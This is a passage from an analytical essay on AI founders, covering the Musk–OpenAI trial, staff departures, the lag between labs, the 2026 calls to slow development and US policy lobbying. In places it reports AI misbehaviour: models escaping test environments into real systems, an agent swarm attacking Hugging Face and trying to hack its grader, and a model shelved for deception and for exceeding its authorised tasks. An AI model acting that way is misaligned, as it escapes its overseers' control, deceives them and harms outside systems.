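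OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit, that his donations came without conditions, and that he sued because he had started a competitor, xAI. Shivon Zilis, who was the go-between in 2017 and has four children with Musk, did not support his account of the founding promises. Musk missed the closing arguments because he was in Beijing with President Trump's delegation.

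Outside lawyers mostly thought Musk's case was weak. Brunson, a commentator on nonprofit law, told Fortune (2026) that nonprofits may own profitable businesses, so it was hard to see a fraud unless someone had explicitly promised Musk never to create such a business. No document presented in the first two weeks of the trial settled the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

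On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charity claim, so it was in time only if he could not reasonably have discovered the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the cap on profits. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims.

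The jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

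Molo called the verdict technical. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it substantive and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Savitt's claim goes too far, but the verdict does mean that the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he could have known about the change. It is some evidence about his credibility on dates, but very little about anyone's motives in 2015.

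Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has filed. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. No appeal ruling had changed the result by late November 2026, when the Chinese news report *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (凤凰网, 2026) described the case as a loss for Musk. It also covers a separate lawsuit in which two of Musk's companies accuse Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the chatbot market. Apple settled in September, and a Texas jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027.

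### How much the documents can show

These emails are more useful than interviews because their writers didn't know how things would turn out. In an interview today, Musk probably wouldn't volunteer that he once preferred an ordinary company, and Brockman probably wouldn't bring up his hopes for a billion dollars. Each side in a lawsuit also has a reason to look for the other's most embarrassing documents, so the record depends less on what either would choose to publish. That doesn't help with phone calls, and OpenAI's claim that Musk needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars rests on its own recollection of one.

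The writers were also trying to persuade each other. Musk had a reason to exaggerate Google's lead in January 2018, because he was offering Tesla as the solution. Brockman's reply that month asked Musk to support a major expansion. Under the heading "Moral high ground", which he described as OpenAI's biggest tool, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He may well have believed this, but he also knew that it would help with recruiting and fundraising. His journal has less of this problem because he was writing for himself, although a passing thought in a diary isn't necessarily a settled intention.

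### Whether fear of one winner created more competitors

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared Google. Musk left shortly after a dispute over whether he might gain too much power, and he started xAI in 2023, two years after Anthropic split from OpenAI. The fear that one founder would win the race may have led more competitors to enter it.

The evidence that the founders acted out of fear of Google is strong for OpenAI but much weaker for xAI. Altman gave this fear as a reason before OpenAI existed, and it kept coming up in private for three years. OpenAI (2025) alleged in a court filing that Musk built a competitor to seize the lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". Musk's fear of Google long predates xAI, so commercial rivalry can't explain everything he did. But he started xAI only after ChatGPT had shown how valuable the technology was, and before that he had been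 predicting OpenAI's failure. The emails date from 2015 to 2018, so they can't establish his motives in 2023.

Fear can also make it rational for a founder to enter a race they think is dangerous. In the two-laboratory game described earlier, being careful carried a 10% risk of disaster and rushing carried 30%. Suppose Google would be careful if left alone, but both laboratories would rush if a second one entered. With enmity e, staying out is worth 0.9(1 − e) to the second founder and entering is worth 0.7(1 − e/2). Entering is better if e is above about 0.36, even though it triples the risk. A founder who really expects a rival to become a dictator would have an enmity close to 1.

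This depends on whether Google would have been careful. Altman argued in 2015 that AI was coming anyway. Google did already have other competitors. Sutskever estimated that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs in 2017, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI. If Google was going to hurry because of Facebook or China, OpenAI's arrival added less danger than the game suggests.

Judging by the sums of money involved, Musk was harder to replace in 2015 than later. His $38 million was enough to help start a serious laboratory, and few people with that much to give were worried about AI. By January 2018 Brockman was reporting a "very large appetite" among investors, and OpenAI went on to raise billions without Musk. Carl Tobias, a law professor, said after the trial that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to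 Elon Musk*, 2026). That is very likely true in 2026, but had OpenAI not started in 2015, another independent competitor to Google might have taken several more years to appear.

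## What changed when founders joined, left or were dismissed

Since 2015 OpenAI's founders have quarrelled and started rival companies, and Altman was dismissed and reinstated within a week. Each change allows a before-and-after test of whether the old company slowed down and how soon the new one caught up. The test is rough because the timing was never random and a model released a few months after someone leaves still contains much of that person's work. Comparing a company with its rivals over the same period helps a little.

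### Altman's dismissal and return

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever, had voted to remove him. The other two were Altman and Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expressed "the utmost confidence" in her, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. By that night three more people had left, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki, according to a report cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

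Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but heard about Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video site Twitch. It also asked Dario Amodei about taking over and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Within hours of Shear's appointment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

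On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By late Tuesday Altman had agreed to return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

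The board had the legal power it needed but still lost. The letter was so effective because Microsoft's offer made the threat easy to carry out. Without that offer, 700 people would have needed a new employer with enough computers for their work, and very few companies had enough. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The letter is therefore an imperfect measure of how many of them thought Altman was irreplaceable. The board never gave them a detailed explanation, and a better-prepared board might have won. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

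Altman was gone for only five days, which is too short to show whether OpenAI would have slowed down without him. If the staff had all moved to Microsoft, they would probably have resumed the same research after some months of disruption, still led by Altman but without a nonprofit board above him. The move would have affected who oversaw the technology much more than how soon it arrived.

### The people who left OpenAI

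Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Several of them had led the work on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that summer. OpenAI still launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, for about a year. No later model has led for as long, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index.

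OpenAI stayed ahead, but it may have slowed down. GPT-3 came out about 16 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came out 33 months after GPT-3. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, because GPT-4 needed a far bigger computer. Nobody can say how much sooner GPT-4 would have arrived if the people behind GPT-3 had stayed.

Anthropic took about three years to get to the front. It trained its first Claude model during 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it until March 2023. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead in February 2024, according to The Decoder. Anthropic later spent a long time behind. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, by a single point, it was the company's first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, ProPakistani reported. By November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two, according to Hong (2026), in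 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Anthropic needed a lot of money as well as talent. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. Murati left that September and started Thinking Machines Lab a few months later. Both companies raised billions of dollars, but neither had a model among the leaders in the autumn 2026 rankings. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so the rankings don't show how far it has got. Several of Murati's co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026.

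OpenAI didn't visibly slow down after Sutskever left either. Four months later it released a preview of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, and the full version led Epoch's index for a little over three months. However, the research behind o1 had begun while he was still there. In the opinion of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, OpenAI would have led the industry on talent if so many people hadn't left.

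In August 2026, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that Google had lost many of its top AI researchers, including its chief scientist, and had suffered setbacks with its Gemini models. Two months later, Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Google model since February (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Some of the researchers who left had presumably worked on it, so the full effect of losing them may not show until 2027.

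### Musk's second company

Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with 11 co-founders, many of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Its first big achievement was Colossus, a data centre built in a disused factory in Memphis, in 122 days by Musk's account. Colossus began with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and FutureSearch reports plans to expand it to more than a million. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a project of that size would normally take years, though he was praising a major customer. Other companies with as much money could have bought the same chips, but none had installed so many in one place so quickly. This is fairly good evidence that Musk personally made a difference to xAI's speed. Two years after the company's launch, its Grok 4 model was briefly at or near the top of some rankings.

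Musk then lost all 11 of his xAI co-founders. Six had left by February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, including Kyle Kosic, who moved to OpenAI, and Igor Babuschkin, who started a venture capital firm. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The last two co-founders had left by the end of that month, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). OpenAI's board had given way when staff threatened to leave, but Musk stayed in charge of xAI even after its senior researchers left.

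It is hard to tell how much these departures hurt, because the rankings conflict. In March 2026 xAI came second on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Stanford HAI (2026) gives ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. These gaps are small, since the 22 points between Anthropic and OpenAI mean that people would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. But in May xAI's Grok 4.3 was only 17th on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). That index relies on harder tasks, such as long pieces of office work.

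Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August and scored 61 on the same index, 23 points more than Grok 4.3. This put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model, and just behind two Claude models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). The company had caught up with OpenAI less than five months after the last co-founder left. In June, SpaceX had agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and 第一财经 reports that some people in the industry linked Grok's progress to the purchase. A company may be able to replace its founding team this quickly only if it can make an acquisition of that size.

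Musk predicted that the next version of Grok would beat every existing model. Grok was still well short of that in late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's best model came sixth, so no SpaceX model ranked higher than seventh.

### Zuckerberg's hiring drive

Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. Zuckerberg responded by investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and putting its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. He also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million each.

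Spending on data centres is far larger. By August 2026, Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year (Scott, 2026, *Meta Platforms Raises AI Infrastructure Spending*). In October it raised the low end of that range to $135 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*). Third-quarter capital spending was nearly double that of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in that quarter, even though its revenue had grown by 26%.

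This money has bought Meta a place close behind the leaders. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 model scored about 67 on a coding index, roughly level with GPT-6 Astra and behind the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which scored 70, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In October another Meta model came first in one of the nine tests in the new Intelligence Index, but Meta, like SpaceX, ranked no higher than seventh overall. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind.

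Money alone doesn't determine a company's rank in the AI race. Anthropic was well ahead of Meta while spending on computing at an annual rate of about $40 billion, less than a third of Meta's capital budget. The comparison is a bit unfair to Meta, because Anthropic mostly rents its computing, while Meta buys equipment that will last for years and also uses it to run Facebook and Instagram.

Zuckerberg's voting control probably made it easier for him to keep spending after Llama 4, since other shareholders couldn't stop him. It isn't the whole explanation, because Microsoft and Amazon are spending on a similar scale and no founder controls either company.

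The table compares how long each new or rebuilt company took to get close to the front.

| Company | Started | First close to the front | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | February 2024, first on Epoch's index | About 3 years |
| xAI | July 2023 | July 2025, with Grok 4 | 2 years |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Not by November 2026 | Over 2 years so far |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Not by November 2026 | Under 2 years so far |
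| Meta's new laboratory | June 2025 | September 2026, in coding only | 15 months |

A famous founder with billions of dollars can get close to the AI frontier in two or three years, but several haven't. Five cases are too few to explain the difference.

### How far behind is the next company?

The time a second company usually takes to match the first gives a rough idea of how much later a capability would have arrived without the first. After GPT-4 had led Epoch's index for a year, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder.

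This differs slightly from the lag between companies, because a company can overtake its own model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro replaced o3. Dividing the gap in scores by the speed at which the best score rises gives another estimate. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google was 3/14 of a year behind, or about 11 weeks. The pace was faster in 2026. OpenAI's best model went from about 152 points in December 2025 to 169 in early September, which is over 20 points a year and would put Google about seven weeks behind.

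These figures are rough because the margin of error on a single model's score is often a couple of points either way. Release dates also don't show what companies have built but not released. Still, both methods put the second or third company at most a few months behind. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also ranks Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third for November.

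A short lag between companies implies that the founders of any one company are highly replaceable, at least in their effect on when new capabilities arrive. Suppose that two companies each reach half of all new capabilities first, and the other follows seven weeks later. Removing one company would delay half of the capabilities by seven weeks, an average delay of three and a half weeks across all of them.

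The typical lag can be misleading, though, because the exceptions matter so much. GPT-4's lead was one of 18 up to mid-2026, but it accounted for more than a quarter of the total time. If OpenAI hadn't existed in 2023, the world might have waited a year for a model that good.

As in the earlier technology races, the observed lag also makes the leader look more replaceable than it was, because followers learn from the leader. Other companies had reasoning models within months of o1, partly because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but China might have taken longer without American models to learn from.

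### What founders can change besides the date

Founders can change how many companies are racing, even if none of them changes the date by much. Of the four companies at the top of Arena in March 2026, one was OpenAI and two were started by people who had left it. Without the group that founded OpenAI in 2015, Google might have had far fewer serious rivals.

The number of competing companies may in turn affect when advanced AI arrives. ChatGPT, for example, alarmed Google's management and led it to rush out its own chatbot. If extra competitors make every company work faster, founders could have brought advanced AI forward by years, even though each company is only weeks ahead of the next. The lags between companies can't show whether this happened, because they all come from a period when many companies were already competing.

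Founders also influence how carefully a company releases its models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. It had already given the model to selected partners so that they could fix their bugs before the public release. In June, 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI. Other AI tools may have found some of them, but the head start probably helped defenders. The head start may not have lasted long, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 162 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. Whether a head start of a few months is enough depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

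Products also differ, but the founders may again be replaceable. Musk priced Grok 4.6 more than 60% below its closest American rivals, but Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored only one point less and cost the same per task. In August Zuckerberg promised "superintelligence for everyone" and released Muse Glimmer, a model that people can download and run on a laptop. Chinese companies were already giving away more capable models. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the leading closed models, according to Epoch AI.

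## The September 2026 calls to slow AI development and what followed

If the leading companies are only weeks apart, a founder who wants to slow the race may not be able to. Autumn 2026 was a fairly direct test of this, because several founders said on the same day that they wanted a slower race.

In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its frontier training by 18 August. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, said he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating each other than about safety. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*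 that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

*'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026) reported that by 11 September OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for slower development. That week its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that OpenAI would work on international rules for when development should slow or stop. So when Amodei published his own call on 12 September, he was giving a detailed plan to people who already partly agreed with him. An employee's resignation had probably drawn more public attention than any founder had.

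### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

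He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have.
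2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. A limit on the overall rate of development would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit on self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

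Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Evaluators let outsiders check whether a company is keeping its promises, but they don't slow it down, and at that point Anthropic had made no promise about speed.

### Who agreed and who objected

Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Musk backed Amodei the same day. Parekh (2026) reported in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Hassabis had also backed him by that night. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would also have them. He added that pacing didn't mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be".

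Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay. Zuckerberg also rejected a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. President Trump also resisted because his administration wanted light regulation and feared losing ground to China. By Parekh's account, Washington called the whole thing a hoax, although the White House later issued an accord that recommended steps similar to the evaluators.

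Commercial interests explain some of this split. A slower race could mean fewer chip sales for Nvidia and might have kept Meta's rivals ahead. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" for those already there. But Google and SpaceX weren't leading either, and Hassabis and Musk still agreed with Amodei. A public endorsement requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what any of them would give up.

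### Why nobody wanted to slow down alone

In the earlier example, two companies each reach half of all new capabilities first, seven weeks ahead of the other. If one of them slows down by six weeks, its half arrives six weeks late and the other half arrives on time, so the average delay is three weeks. If it slows down by six months, its rival reaches that half first, seven weeks late, so the average delay is only three and a half weeks. If both slow down by six months, everything arrives six months late.

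A single company can therefore delay a new capability by no more than its lead, however cautious its founder is. The real limit may be a little higher, because followers learn from the leader and may slow down if it does. Waiting longer than that loses the company customers and hardly delays the capability. This is a good reason for a founder to ask others to slow down too, and Amodei made a version of this argument when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial position or giving up America's lead.

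American antitrust law makes a coordinated slowdown hard to arrange. Any company may slow down by itself, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can be illegal, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to restrict competitive bidding to protect public safety.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If the subscribers are right, the endorsements were a real commitment to restrict what customers could buy, and critics who thought they were empty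 talk were wrong.

Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share safety methods and invite evaluators in without a waiver. An agreement on how fast to train models would slow the race most, but it is much riskier legally. The law never stopped a company from waiting on its own, however, so it can't explain why a company did so little by itself.

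### Delays at OpenAI

At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

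Giving up a nearly finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision fits sincere concern better than a wish for publicity. But customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so the company might have held it back for purely commercial reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was also short.

The training pause is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI paused in August, before a slowdown became a popular cause, which is evidence against publicity as the motive. But one of its own models had just escaped, and carrying on would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a training delay to September, so there may have been a second one.

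*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it wouldn't go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Staying private would have spared it some pressure from shareholders. But OpenAI had already been weighing the advantages of doing so, so we can't infer much about its motives from the decision.

In early November Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case that people would stay in control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). On 30 November, in the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can get, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI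 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The two positions are compatible only if the limits are well above what OpenAI can build now.

### Delays at Anthropic

Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a possible federal law and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff had moved from improving models to alignment and security, and that more than 100 others, including some of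 the most senior, were following.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A leading model typically stays on top for seven weeks, so six weeks is most of that time. But he had said in September that the world could use an extra year or two, and six weeks is only about a ninth of a year.

The staff moves are probably the best evidence that Amodei meant what he said. They take people off the work that keeps Anthropic competitive, and employees would notice if the moves were fake. After Coxon, nobody at Anthropic could assume that unhappy employees would keep quiet. The delay is harder to check, because outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

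Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The difference matters less than it seems because Anthropic can keep using its previous model during the wait. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Suppose the previous model speeds up research 1.9 times and the new one r times. A wait of w days then sets Anthropic back by roughly w × (1 − 1.9/r) days.

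| Wait | Time lost if r = 2.2 | Time lost if r = 10 | Most generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 11 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 8 days | 49 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 12 days | 73 days | 4 |

At close to the present pace, even a 90-day wait would delay each Anthropic model by less than two weeks. The wait would therefore matter only if AI began to improve itself much faster, and a 14-day wait would then leave people little time to study each model. The last column shows how many times a year a new model could help build its successor if training took no time.

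The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, takes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. That is plausible, because a sincere founder might accept a long wait only if competitors had to accept it too. But a founder who wanted good publicity would also pick the shorter wait, so the choice of 14 days doesn't show whether the founder was sincere.

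### Sincerity, publicity and the share sale

Anthropic's share sale is the hardest fact to reconcile with a wish to slow down. David Karpf, a critic of technology companies, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the sale. Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Its new shareholders will expect growth. The best defence is that Anthropic needed the money to meet its spending commitments, though it chose to make them.

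The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and more than a thousand others had signed it by 24 November. It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The number of signatures proves little about anyone's motives, particularly as the signers included people who want AI to go faster. The organisers had a stronger point when they cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, seven months before it asked the industry to slow down. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic's new steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them just as easily.

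Other evidence fits either explanation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers saw no slowdown. But the companies had probably done much of the work on both models before September, and a slowdown in training would affect releases only months later. Spending also fits both explanations. Meta increased its planned spending in October, as one would expect given Zuckerberg's opposition, and Anthropic has to pay for the computers it ordered whether it uses them to train new models, study their safety or serve customers.

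Anthropic kept the one firm promise in the September essay by letting METR in. The result METR published would worry anyone concerned about recursive self-improvement, but investors deciding whether to buy the shares that month could have read it as good news.

Even a sincere founder can speed up the race. Amodei argues that Anthropic reduces the overall risk by setting an example, and that the example is more powerful when the company leads. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the example isn't worth the acceleration, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions, which he considers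 woefully inadequate. Amodei's story about recruits suggests that other companies do copy some good practices, but it doesn't show whether this makes up for the extra speed.

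## How founders affected US decisions on AI rules and chips

Amodei's plan for a slower race needed the US government's help, but other founders had spent months asking President Trump for lighter rules. The results alone can't show whether those founders changed his decisions or only asked for what he already wanted.

Process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to test what caused it, is a way to tell these cases apart. The researcher establishes who proposed what, who reached the president, and what changed and when, then asks what else could explain the result. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished such tests by how much they prove. Failing a "hoop" test rules an explanation out. For example, if a founder's phone call caused Trump to drop a draft order, the call must have come before he dropped it. A "smoking gun", such as a note from Trump telling staff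 to drop the order because of the call, would nearly settle the matter. Not finding such a note would prove little, because presidents rarely write them.

Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a founder's call caused Trump to drop a rule, and then learn that he dropped it soon after the call. We would see this timing perhaps 90% of the time if the call mattered, but we might also see it 60% of the time if he was going to drop the rule anyway, because founders tend to call when a decision is near. The chance that the call mattered therefore rises only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If a note citing the call would turn up in 20% of the cases where the call mattered and 1% of the others, finding one would raise the chance from 50% to 95%. Nearly all the evidence about Trump's AI decisions is of the weaker kind, based on timing.

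### The order that Trump postponed in May

In early May 2026 the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the change in position to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself. By 21 May, when Trump was due to sign the order, the vetting had become voluntary, and companies could share a model with the government for up to 90 days before releasing it.

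Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken to Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks since the previous evening. Sacks is a technology investor who was Trump's AI czar for the first year of Trump's second term. Semafor reported that the opponents also had allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office, and that OpenAI supported the order. In early June Trump signed a version with a weaker review.

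The timing is fairly good evidence that lobbying worked, because Trump would presumably have gone ahead with a planned signing if nobody had objected. But one of Axios's sources said the main reason he backed off was that he "just hates regulation". The plan had also shrunk from formal vetting to voluntary testing before these conversations. On the other hand, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's political base favoured regulating AI, so he had a political reason to sign.

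Even if the three men changed Trump's mind together, each one's effect may have been small. If each had an independent 50% chance of persuading him, the chance that at least one of them would persuade him would be 87.5%. Without Musk, for example, it would be 75%, only 12.5 percentage points lower.

### The regulator modelled on FINRA

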